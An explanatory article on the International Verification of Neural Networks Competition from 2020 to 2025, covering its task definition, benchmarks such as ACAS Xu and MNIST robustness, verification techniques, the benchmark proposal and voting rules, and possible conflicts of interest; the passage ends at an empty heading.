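# Benchmark selection in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, 2020 to 2025

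## What is a tool in the competition asked to prove?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between programs that try to prove statements about neural networks. Researchers set it up in 2020, when verification tools had become so numerous and specialised that practitioners could hardly tell which one to use. Each competing program, called a *verifier* or tool, receives a trained network and a *property*, which specifies a condition on the network's inputs and the condition its outputs must then meet. The tool must prove that the property holds or produce an input that breaks it. Participants and outside groups, some from industry, propose the networks and properties. Since 2024, participants have also voted on which of these count toward the main ranking.

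A network is, for this purpose, just a function $N$ from a list of numbers to a list of numbers. Write $\phi$ for the set of inputs that the property covers and $\psi$ for the set of acceptable outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the task as proving

$$\forall x:\ x \in \phi \Rightarrow N(x) \in \psi.$$

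In practice tools work on the negation, which describes a counterexample:

$$\exists x:\ x \in \phi \ \text{ and } \ N(x) \notin \psi.$$

If such an $x$ exists, the instance is SAT (satisfiable) and the property is false. Otherwise, it is UNSAT and the property is true. The labels come from logic solvers and are counterintuitive, since UNSAT is usually the result an engineer wants.

A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and look at the output. An UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs, and the competition has no comparable test for it, so trust in the answer depends heavily on the tool being *sound*, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

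### Local robustness of a digit classifier

MNIST is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. A classifier for it takes 784 numbers and returns ten scores, one per digit, and the highest score is its answer. Local robustness means that this answer stays the same for every input within a given distance of one example. For an image $x$ of the digit $t$ and a distance $\epsilon$, the tool must prove

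$$\arg\max_i N(x')_i = t \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The norm $\|x-x'\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The set of permitted images, called an $\ell_\infty$ ball, is therefore a box in which each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, independently of the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 allows each pixel to shift by about 8 of 255 grey levels. A counterexample is any image in the box for which any of the nine other digits scores at least as high as $t$.

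This is a modest property. A proof for one handwritten 7 gives no guarantee about another, and a network that answered "7" to every image would be robust around all of them. The property is appealing because it can be specified with just a labelled image and a number $\epsilon$, without defining what a 7 is.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an *instance* as one network, one property and one time limit, and a *benchmark* as a set of related instances. The time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours. Each benchmark counts equally in the ranking, however many instances it has.

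Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describe an MNIST benchmark in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. Its proposers took three networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 neurons, drew 15 correctly classified images, and set $\epsilon$ to 0.03 and to 0.05. Every combination of network, image and $\epsilon$ was an instance, for a total of 90. The time limit was two minutes for each of the 30 instances on the smallest network and five minutes for each of the other 60, or exactly six hours in total.

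### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The second example, ACAS Xu, is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory available on certified flight hardware, and then explored neural networks as a replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

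Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the option with the *lowest* score is the advice. It has 300 neurons in 6 layers between the inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 parameters (weights and offsets), which is tiny by modern standards.

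Developers had already run an earlier version of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs are continuous, so a fault can lie between any two tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties with exact input ranges and tried to prove them. Property 3, for instance, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and heading toward the aircraft, with both flying faster than about 960 feet per second. In that case the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

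| Property | Requirement | Networks checked in VNN-COMP | Result with Reluplex, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1500 | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | 45 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 45 | Proved on 42 |
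| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 45 | Proved on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated |
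| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which gives 180 instances, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for 186 in total. With a limit of 116 seconds per instance, the whole set takes at most 21,576 seconds, just under six hours. The benchmark has barely changed since, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists 45 networks, 10 properties, 186 instances and six hours.

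Unlike local robustness, which covers the surroundings of one data point, these properties cover regions of flight situations that a person chose for a reason. Some of the regions are very large, and property 7 spans nearly the whole input space. At most five inputs vary, compared with 784 for a digit. A SAT answer does not always indicate a fault. Katz and colleagues found violations of property 2 on 35 networks but later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are deliberately biased toward repeating their previous advisory. For property 8, however, the counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown.

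Later tools had good reasons to keep returning to this set. Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers coped with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, so 300 neurons was a large step. The networks had a real safety purpose, the implementation and experiments were online, and the published results left obvious room to improve. Reluplex took 50 hours on property 6 for the one network tested. The same paper also defined local robustness precisely and tested it at five points with five distances each, though on an ACAS Xu network, not on images. Image classifiers suit that definition well because a dataset such as MNIST already supplies thousands of labelled examples. In the first competition, in 2020, the category for plain fully connected ReLU networks consisted of one ACAS Xu benchmark and one MNIST benchmark.

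### The files a tool receives

Since 2021 the competition has used two standard formats. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores the network. VNN-LIB, a small text language, stores the property. In the older version of VNN-LIB that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out to replace, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. A file is a list of assertions about them. With "clear of conflict" as Y0, the output half of property 3 would read:

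```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

These lines describe the *violation*, in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. VNN-LIB can only express whether an input meeting given conditions exists, so whoever writes the property must first negate it by hand, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. For local robustness the negation is an "or" over the nine wrong digits, while for property 3 it is an "and" over four comparisons. The old version of VNN-LIB also assumes a single network with one input list and one output list, which some proposers have had to work around.

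### Why it is hard, and what tools do about it

Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU neuron, which computes $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the values from the layer before. A ReLU is either active (it outputs $z$) or inactive (it outputs 0). If the state of every ReLU were known, the network would be a linear function and an ordinary linear-programming solver could settle the question. But each ReLU can split the problem into two cases, so $n$ ReLUs can produce as many as $2^n$. One ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any formula of 3-SAT, a classic hard logic puzzle, into a ReLU network and a property. No known method is fast on every such problem. Particular problems can be much easier, and Reluplex often needed to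 split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

**Bound propagation** avoids the cases by computing guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer. Katz and colleagues use a toy network with one input $x$ and two hidden ReLUs, whose output is $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, or $|x|$. Suppose $x$ ranges from −1 to 1 and the property is that the output stays below 1.5, which is true because the output never exceeds 1. The crudest method tracks an interval for each neuron. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2 and cannot prove the property. This bound is correct but loose, because the two neurons never reach 1 together. CROWN, a widely used refinement, uses linear functions of the input as bounds instead of numbers. Between −1 and 1, $\max(0,z)$ never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$, so the output is at most $(x+1)/2 + (-x+1)/2 = 1$, which proves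 the property. In a larger network, some looseness remains at each layer and accumulates, so a proof can fail even when the property is true.

**Branch and bound** returns to checking cases, but only where the bounds are too loose to give a proof. A tool that has only the crude intervals can split the toy problem at $x = 0$. For positive $x$ the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so the total is at most 1. The same argument works for negative $x$ with the ReLUs swapped, so the tool has proved both halves and therefore the whole problem. On a real instance the tool computes bounds for each subproblem, discards the subproblems it has proved, and splits the others again. It can split on the state of a ReLU or on the range of an input. OVAL, a tool from the University of Oxford that competed in 2021, normally splits on ReLUs but can switch to inputs when there are few of them. For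 ReLU networks this process reaches a definite answer if it runs long enough, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of successive splits, and the competition sets a time limit. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2021, 2022 and 2025, combines branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds on graphics processors.

**A PGD attack** (projected gradient descent) instead looks for a counterexample. It starts at a permitted input and takes small steps in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, pulling the input back whenever a step leaves the permitted region. If it finds a violation, the instance is SAT, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. In a variant of the toy problem, $x$ runs from −1 to 0.5 and the output must stay below 0.8. An attack that starts at 0.2 climbs to $x = 0.5$, where the output is 0.5, and stops there. It misses the violation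 at $x = -1$, where the output is 1. Restarting from other points would help here, but no number of restarts can cover the whole permitted region when there are 784 inputs.

Many verifiers run a quick attack first and attempt a proof afterwards. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in 2026, only tries PGD and then two versions of CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them gives an answer. Figures from Bak and colleagues for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, show how much such a pipeline can leave undecided. With $\epsilon$ at 2/255, the network still classified 61.41% of the test images correctly under a 100-step attack with five restarts, but plain CROWN proved robustness for only 0.24%. Nearly all the images that withstood the attack therefore had neither a counterexample nor a proof.

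## Who proposes the benchmarks, and who decides which are scored?

Mostly the competitors do both, under rules that the organisers have rewritten several times.

### From a friendly comparison to a vote

The 2020 edition had no winner, so it needed no rule about scoring. Eight teams ran their tools on their own machines, on five benchmarks in three categories: fully connected networks with ReLUs, those with smoother activation functions (sigmoid and tanh), and convolutional networks, which are the usual kind for images. Only one team attempted all three categories. Brix and colleagues describe the year as preparation for later editions, meant to start building agreement on common problems and formats.

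The competition introduced rankings in 2021 and let each team propose one benchmark, subject to the six-hour limit. Bak and colleagues report that all the participants then met online on 1 June to agree on the rules and the benchmarks. There were eight scored benchmarks and an unscored one, cifar2020, which reused networks from the first year to measure the field's progress. Because the scored benchmarks had equal weight, a team's own proposal could account for at most an eighth of the available points.

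In 2022 each team's quota rose to two benchmarks, and a team could use it to endorse someone else's benchmark instead of submitting its own. Companies could therefore take part without entering a verifier. Chongqing Changan Automobile proposed a benchmark on picking out cars in photographs, and Collins Aerospace proposed one on predicting how long aircraft components will last. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists 12 scored benchmarks and two unscored ones, cifar2020 and ACAS Xu. The organisers also added a three-hour minimum for the total of a benchmark's time limits, which could not exceed six hours.

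In 2023 seven teams competed on ten scored benchmarks, with four more unscored. By then the variety of benchmarks had become a problem for some teams. Teams had registered 18 tools in 2022 but submitted only 11, and Brix and colleagues suspected that supporting so many kinds of network took more effort than some developers could put in. In the 2024 call for participation, the organisers cited feedback on the 2023 edition that some teams had been unable to take part because many of the proposed benchmarks had novel architectures, and there was often too little time to adapt a tool to them. At that point the organisers planned to have one track for existing benchmarks and another for new ones.

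A benchmark's track depends on votes, not on its age. Under the rule in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark enters the regular track if at least 50% of the tool participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote but falls short of half. A benchmark with no votes would go unscored, but all 20 benchmarks in 2024 and all 25 in 2025 got at least one. If the eight teams that submitted tools in 2024 were also the voters, four votes were enough for the regular track. The rule as printed doesn't stop a team from voting for its own proposal, and that one vote would be enough for the extended track.

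VGGNet16, a very large image classifier in the competition since 2022, went into the extended track, while two benchmarks prepared for 2024 (LinearizeNN, on an aircraft taxiing controller, and one from the CORA team) went straight into the regular track, so the tracks do not seem to separate old benchmarks from new ones. Many of the extended benchmarks have features that are difficult for verifiers, such as trigonometric functions, softmax layers or very large inputs. Only four of the eight tools have a score on that track for 2024. Teams probably voted largely for benchmarks their tools could run, which would at least serve the original purpose of sparing them a rush to support new architectures.

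The same split held in 2025. All 20 benchmarks from 2024 returned in the same tracks, one of them in a reworked form. Only the five new benchmarks needed a track, and four of them entered the regular one. The change had little visible effect on attracting teams, though. Seven teams competed in 2023 and eight in 2024. In 2025, eight submitted tools, but one withdrew during the evaluation.

### The calendar and the random instances

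Since 2021 each edition has run from about February to July. The organisers invite participants and settle the rules in spring, proposers submit benchmarks between April and June, and teams submit their tools at the end of June or in mid-July. Discussion is public. VNN-COMP (2022) directed participants to GitHub to discuss rules and benchmarks, and later editions kept separate threads there for rules, benchmarks and tool submissions.

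Anyone who registers early enough can have a say in the rules and benchmarks. In March 2024, Johnson (2024) asked tool developers and benchmark proposers, in *VNN-COMP'24 Final Call for Participation*, to register that week if they wanted to help finalise the rules and benchmarks. Proposing a benchmark is also easy, at least formally. On its 2025 submission site, VNN-COMP invited people to create an account and submit a benchmark or a tool.

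Fewer people can vote on benchmarks than can propose them. VNN-COMP (2025) gave each tool team one ballot, so a proposer without a tool could not vote on which track a benchmark entered. Voting ran from 10 to 16 June. The organisers fixed the two tracks on 21 June and posted the voting results in a public GitHub discussion. Tools were due on 14 July, so teams had 23 days to work knowing which benchmarks would count toward the main ranking. The VNN-COMP (2026) calendar also places the vote between benchmark submission and tool submission.

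A proposal can also change after submission. Brix and colleagues advise benchmark authors to expect questions and requests for modifications while tool developers add support for the networks. An outside proposer therefore negotiates with the people whose tools the benchmark will test.

Every team sees the benchmarks weeks before it submits its tool, so a team could tune its tool to the published instances. The organisers therefore change the instances after the tools are in. In 2021 they encouraged proposers to supply a script that generates new random instances for the final evaluation, and in 2022 they made randomisation mandatory.

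Such a script takes a *seed*, a number that determines all its random choices. For the MNIST benchmark described earlier, a new seed would select 15 other handwritten digits but keep the same three networks and two values of $\epsilon$. Collins Aerospace's script picks random points from a test dataset and builds properties around them. Teams develop their tools on one set of instances and fix their settings before the final set becomes public. The networks usually stay the same, and the rules allowed teams to tune a tool for each benchmark. A later section discusses how much protection this leaves.

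Some benchmarks have little or nothing to randomise. ACAS Xu has fixed networks and hand-written properties, so its instances are identical every year. The cifar2020 benchmark always uses the first 100 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. These were also the two benchmarks left unscored in 2022, the first year randomisation was compulsory. That rule may be why, although cifar2020 had already been unscored in 2021. ACAS Xu was scored again by 2024, and participants voted it into the regular track in both 2024 and 2025. TLLVerifyBench, a set of specially structured networks with two inputs, is less fixed. It has a pool of 240 ready-made networks, and the time limit alone determines which of them a run includes.

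### Counting the proposers

The organisers reproduce the proposers' own benchmark descriptions in their yearly reports, usually with the name of a person or team. The table counts these descriptions for two early and two recent editions. A team counts as competing if that year's final ranking includes its tool.

| Edition | Scored benchmarks | α,β-CROWN team | Other competing teams | Proposers without a competing tool | No proposer named |
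|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Competitors supplied seven of the eight benchmarks in 2021 but 12 of the 25 in 2025, so the competition did open up. Over the same period, however, the share supplied by the α,β-CROWN team, which finished first in all four of these editions, rose from one in eight to more than one in four. The team supplied one of the competitors' seven benchmarks in 2021 and seven of their 12 in 2025.

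Five benchmarks had no named proposer in 2024, so the figures for that year may be incomplete. One of them, an object-detection benchmark called Yolo, is listed under the α,β-CROWN team's name in 2025. If that team also proposed it in 2024, the team's total for that year was six.

Of the team's seven benchmarks in 2025, only SoundnessBench was entirely new. Five had been in the 2024 competition under the same names, and a sixth, on the stability of a drone controller, reworked one from that year. Benchmarks tend to stay in the competition, so a team that keeps proposing new ones accumulates them. A team can also gain benchmarks when an existing one is split. In 2022 the team proposed one benchmark of large image classifiers covering two datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. By 2024 this had become two benchmarks, one for each dataset. Both are in the regular track, so the same family of networks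 now counts twice.

The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues lists seven benchmarks from the team, four of them among the 16 in the regular track. Stony Brook University, home of the verifier nnenum, is next with three, two of them in the regular track. The CORA team at the Technical University of Munich and the NeuralSAT team at George Mason University have one each.

The other named proposers include Collins Aerospace, whose maintenance benchmark from 2022 is still included. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory contributed a benchmark on power grids, and two researchers at the West University of Timișoara contributed one on traffic signs. Marco Casadio and three colleagues proposed safeNLP, in which a network classifies sentences, for example by recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Edoardo Manino of the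 University of Manchester built SAT ReLU, a set of logic puzzles with known answers, to catch bugs in verifiers.

Some of these outsiders had taken part in earlier years. The Marabou team, which proposed a benchmark on distorted digits, came third in 2024 but did not enter in 2025. James Ferlez, who proposed TLLVerifyBench, entered a tool in 2022. One of the five proposers of MetaRoom, a benchmark on camera movement, was a developer of α,β-CROWN in 2022. Changliu Liu, who co-proposed a benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, entered a tool in 2021 and co-wrote the competition's 2021 and 2022 reports. If "outsider" means someone with no history in the competition, the number for 2025 is closer to five than to nine.

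Industry's role has not grown much either. Two of the 12 scored entries in 2022 came from companies. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues credit only one company, Collins Aerospace, with a proposal. Another benchmark bears the company's name but has no description. Changan Automobile's benchmark does not appear in the lists for 2024 or 2025.

The counts show no consistent preference among voters for competitors' proposals. In 2024, seven of the ten benchmarks from competing teams entered the regular track, against five of the other ten. In 2025, seven of 12 did, against nine of the other 13. The α,β-CROWN team did no better than average, with three of its five benchmarks in the regular track in 2024 and four of its seven in 2025. These numbers are small, and the two years are not independent, because the earlier benchmarks all kept their tracks in 2025.

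### Why let competitors set the test?

Outside the competition, many of the dozens of verification papers published each year introduce a new method together with a new benchmark to test it on. The organisers, Brix and colleagues, point out that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method to that benchmark than into tuning the methods they compare it with. These researchers also have a conflict of interest, and nobody else is there to check it. In the competition, each team must also attempt the problems that its rivals chose.

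They also want a broad range of benchmarks. With proposals from participants and industry, the results can show which tools suit unusual problems, as well as which are best on the standard ones. Brix and colleagues even encourage developers of highly specialised tools to submit a benchmark that shows off the specialisation. Ferlez did this in 2022 with FastBATLLNN, which works only on the type of network in TLLVerifyBench, the benchmark he proposed. The tool got the maximum of 100 points on that benchmark and none on any other, and finished ninth of 11 tools. The winner had 1,274.9 points. Because benchmarks are weighted equally, proposing one that suits your own tool is fairly harmless when the tool is good at only one thing.

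Another advantage of having verifier developers propose benchmarks is that they know where verifiers fail. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of small vision transformers, which contain operations that many tools handle badly. In 2024 the team found that the competition version of Marabou gave unsound results on it. Marabou passed part of the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. Someone who doesn't build verifiers might well have missed this error.

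But the same example shows what a competitor gains by proposing a benchmark. The transformer benchmark grew out of the team's own research on GenBaB, a component of α,β-CROWN, so the team already had a technique for that type of problem when rivals first saw the networks. The networks in CORA's benchmark also come from its team's own research, in this case on training, and some of them were trained with the team's own method. The team chose short time limits to reward fast verification. Both teams gave sensible public reasons for their choices. Still, a proposer chooses the networks, the properties and the time limits, and can hardly avoid knowing how its own tool performs on them.

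A proposal can also deprive rivals of points by requiring something that their tools lack. In 2021 the α,β-CROWN team proposed residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers, and said it wanted to push other developers beyond simple feedforward designs. Five of the 12 teams took part in that benchmark, and the other seven received no points for it. The push was reasonable because residual networks are common in practice, but the α,β-CROWN team's own tool could already handle them.

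SoundnessBench raises a more specific concern. The α,β-CROWN team built it to expose unsound verifiers by planting counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. Every instance is SAT, so a tool that reports UNSAT probably has a bug. The benchmark was in the regular track in 2025, so the team earned points for instances in which it had hidden the counterexamples itself. Other teams could read in the description that every instance was SAT, but they still had to find the counterexamples to score. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that anyone exploited it. The answers to Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, half SAT and half UNSAT, were also known in advance, but he had no tool in the ranking.

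It is doubtful that all this has helped the winner much. In 2024 α,β-CROWN scored the maximum 1,200 points on the 12 regular benchmarks, so no tool beat it on any of them, including the nine that its team is not credited with proposing. Its lead was even larger on the extended track, where it scored more than twice as much as the runner-up, so the vote kept some of its strongest results out of the main ranking. Self-serving proposals can't explain these results. They may matter more for mid-ranked tools, whose scores are closer together, and for the field's priorities, since a scored benchmark gives every other team a reason to spend months supporting a new kind of network.

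Some of the people who run the competition also have overlapping roles. Stanley Bak has co-written the report on every edition in the table, leads the nnenum team, and contributed to all three of Stony Brook's benchmarks in 2025. Mark Niklas Müller was first author of the report on the 2022 edition, in which his team proposed a benchmark and its tool, MN-BaB, came second. Christopher Brix was first author of the report on the 2024 edition, where the α,β-CROWN team thanks him for contributing to the verifier's development and adds that he did not work directly on the competition's benchmarks. All of this is public, and it may be hard to avoid in a field this small. While planning the 2025 edition, the organisers asked for more people to join them and suggested publishing papers about benchmarks, which would give outsiders some academic credit for proposing one. Competition papers appeared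 in 2025, open to both tool and benchmark participants, and members of the tool teams reviewed them.

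## Which networks and properties were scored from 2020 to 2022?

The first edition, in 2020, had no ranking, but teams reused several networks from its five benchmarks in later years under new names. Most of the growth in the number of benchmarks from 2020 to 2022 came from outside image classification. Image classifiers made up four of the five benchmarks in 2020, six of the eight in 2021 and six of the 12 in 2022.

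### 2020: digits, small photographs and ACAS Xu

Before they had any benchmarks, the organisers wrote on the page for the host workshop, VNN20 (2020), that they expected to group problems by the layers and activation functions that tools supported, since many tools accepted ReLUs and few accepted smoother functions such as tanh. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) lists 18 entrants who had meant to take part before the pandemic. Only eight teams did, and six tools submitted results on ACAS Xu.

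According to VNN-COMP, the organisers' report on the 2020 competition exists only as a document on Overleaf, a website for writing papers together. Brix and colleagues describe each 2020 category in a single line and don't say who proposed it. So most of the detail below comes from what participants wrote afterwards.

| Benchmark | Networks | Property | Source of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 fully connected, ReLU | Ten hand-written properties | Katz and colleagues |
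| MNIST, fully connected | 3 with ReLUs | Local robustness | Imperial College London |
| MNIST, smooth activations | Fully connected, sigmoid and tanh | Local robustness | Not named |
| MNIST, convolutional | Convolutional | Local robustness | Not named |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 3 OVAL networks, 2 COLT networks | Local robustness | Lu and Kumar (OVAL networks) |

VNN-COMP described its 2020 repository as mostly image classifiers, with ACAS Xu as the exception. The three fully connected MNIST networks came from SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that also entered two tools, Venus and VeriNet. Competitors therefore supplied part of the test from the start. The VeriNet team almost certainly proposed the same networks again in 2021, since Bak and colleagues trace its 2021 benchmark to the 2020 edition.

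*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives the fullest account of the CIFAR-10 networks, which it reuses to test a new verifier. Three of them, with between 3,172 and 6,756 ReLUs, belong to the OVAL set, which Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar had built to test a method for choosing where to split. Each OVAL property specifies one wrong class, and the tool has to show that no permitted change to the photograph makes the network score that class above the correct one.

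The other two networks were trained with COLT, a method that aims for provable robustness. One has to withstand changes of 2/255 and the other changes of 8/255, and the tool must rule out all nine wrong classes. The benchmark used the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, minus those that the network misclassified, which left 82 images for one network and 56 for the other. With five minutes per image, VeriNet failed to settle 19 images on each network, while ERAN and nnenum each failed on between 22 and 24. These results are weak evidence of relative speed, because VeriNet ran on an eight-core desktop processor and nnenum on a 40-core cloud server, but they show how much of a fairly small benchmark the tools could not settle in 2020.

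Two published figures about these networks look wrong. Brix and colleagues put the largest network of 2020 at 855,600 parameters, but both COLT networks have a layer connecting 8,192 values to 250 neurons, which alone needs more than two million weights. The 2021 paper gives 16,643 ReLUs for the 2/255 network and 49,411 for the 8/255 network, but the layer sizes printed beside those totals imply that they are swapped.

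### 2021: residual connections, pooling and a database

In the 2021 report by Bak and colleagues, each team listed the benchmarks it attempted. The last column of the table shows how many teams listed each one.

| Benchmark | Proposer | Networks | Property | Teams, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | Not named | 45 aircraft controllers | Ten hand-written properties | 12 |
| mnistfc | VeriNet | 3 fully connected, MNIST | Robustness, ε = 0.03 and 0.05 | 10 |
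| eran | ERAN | 1 ReLU, 1 sigmoid, MNIST | Robustness, ε = 0.015 and 0.012 | 8 |
| nn4sys | NV.jl | 6 database indexes | Bounded prediction error | 8 |
| oval21 | OVAL | 3 convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Robustness, separate ε for each image | 8 |
| verivital | VeriVITAL | 2 with pooling, MNIST | Robustness, ε from 0.004 to 0.04 | 7 |
| marabou-cifar10 | Marabou | 3 convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Robustness against one wrong class, ε = 0.012 and 0.024 | 6 |
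| cifar10_resnet | α,β-CROWN | 2 residual, CIFAR-10 | Robustness, ε = 2/255 and 1/255 | 5 |

Every team attempted ACAS Xu, and 10 of the 12 attempted the plain MNIST networks. Fewer than half attempted the residual networks. A team that wanted to enter with modest effort could start with the two oldest problems, which is one practical reason they remained in use for so long.

**Residual connections.** A residual block computes $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ is the function computed by the layers inside it. A tool that supports this structure can still produce loose bounds if it ignores that $F(x)$ depends on $x$. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $F(x) = -x$, the sum is always 0, but a tool that bounds the two terms separately and adds the intervals gets a range from −2 to 2.

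The α,β-CROWN team supplied one network with two such blocks and 6,244 ReLUs, and another with four blocks and 14,436 ReLUs. It left out batch normalisation (a rescaling step common in image networks) and pooling to keep the rest of the problem simple. The smaller network had 48 images and the larger had 24, with five minutes allowed per image, for a total of six hours.

A pooling layer shrinks an image by replacing each small patch with one number, usually the average or the maximum. Averaging is linear, so verifiers can handle it easily. Taking the maximum is not, but a tool can rewrite it with ReLUs because $\max(a,b) = b + \max(0, a-b)$. The developer of nnenum did this in 2022, using conversion code from a tool called DNNV.

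The VeriVITAL team at Vanderbilt University, which entered the tool NNV, proposed two MNIST networks, one with average pooling and one with max pooling, and tested both on 20 images. For average pooling, it allowed pixel changes of 0.02 and 0.04, or about 5 and 10 of 255 grey levels. For max pooling, it allowed only 0.004, about one grey level, and gave tools seven minutes instead of five. The team doesn't explain the difference, but presumably chose these settings because the maximum was much harder to bound.

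The ERAN team wanted to find out how the choice of activation function affects what a tool can prove. Their benchmark paired a ReLU network of eight hidden layers with a sigmoid network of six, each layer 200 neurons wide, and used 36 MNIST images for each network. A tool can split a ReLU into two linear cases, active and inactive, but a sigmoid is a smooth curve that cannot be split into a finite number of linear cases. The two networks also differ in depth and in how much the input may change, so any of these three differences could cause a gap between their results.

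The marabou-cifar10 properties test a weaker kind of robustness. Like the older OVAL properties, each one rules out only a single wrong class, and the Marabou team always chose the next class in the dataset's numbering. For a photograph of a cat, that class is "deer", so the property can hold even if a tiny change makes the network classify the cat as a dog. A proof needs one comparison between classes instead of nine. The three networks have 2,568, 4,944 and 10,528 ReLUs.

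The OVAL team's 2021 benchmark, oval21, had three networks with the same numbers of ReLUs as the team's 2020 networks, but it now required robustness against all nine wrong classes. It used only ten images per network, with a limit of 12 minutes per image. The team chose a separate $\epsilon$ for each image, up to 16/255, to avoid instances that every tool or no tool could solve.

The remaining new benchmark, nn4sys, was the first unrelated to images or aircraft. Its networks take a database key and predict where the record is stored, and the property limits how far off the prediction may be.

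Brix and colleagues count eight scored benchmarks and one unscored benchmark for 2021, as does the yearly report by Bak and colleagues. Brix and colleagues also break the benchmarks down by network type, and that breakdown adds up to nine because it includes the unscored cifar2020. The yearly report lists the largest nn4sys network at 336.5M, while Brix and colleagues give a maximum of 42,059,431 parameters for the year. Both figures fit the same network if the yearly report lists file sizes, since 42,059,431 parameters at eight bytes each take up 336.5 million bytes. The report lists 54.6k for an ACAS Xu network of about 13,000 parameters, which is also consistent with a file size, at four bytes per parameter.

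### 2022: twelve benchmarks, half of them not image classifiers

Müller and colleagues list these scored benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proposer | Networks | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FC | VeriNet | Same as mnistfc in 2021 | Same as in 2021 |
| Oval21 | OVAL | Same as in 2021 | Same as in 2021 |
| NN4Sys | α,β-CROWN, with Northeastern University | Database indexing and size estimates for queries | Bounded error, monotonicity |
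| Large ResNets | α,β-CROWN | 4 for CIFAR-100, 1 for TinyImageNet | Robustness, ε = 1/255 |
| SRI ResNet A/B | MN-BaB | 2 residual, CIFAR-10 | Robustness, separate ε for each image |
| Cifar Bias Field | VeriNet | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Robustness to smooth brightness changes |
| VGGNet16 | Stanley Bak | 1 for ImageNet | Robustness to changes in some of the pixels |
| Carvana UNet | Changan Automobile | 2 for image segmentation | At least about 90% of pixels stay correct |
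| Collins RUL CNN | Collins Aerospace | 3 for predicting component life | Robustness, monotonicity, if-then |
| RL Benchmarks | Veena Krish, Stony Brook University | Small controllers | Sensor noise does not change the command |
| Reach Prob Density | Stanley Bak | Models of how probability spreads | Limits on states and their probability |
| TLL Verify Bench | James Ferlez | Two-level lattice networks | Output stays above or below a number |

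#### Larger image classifiers

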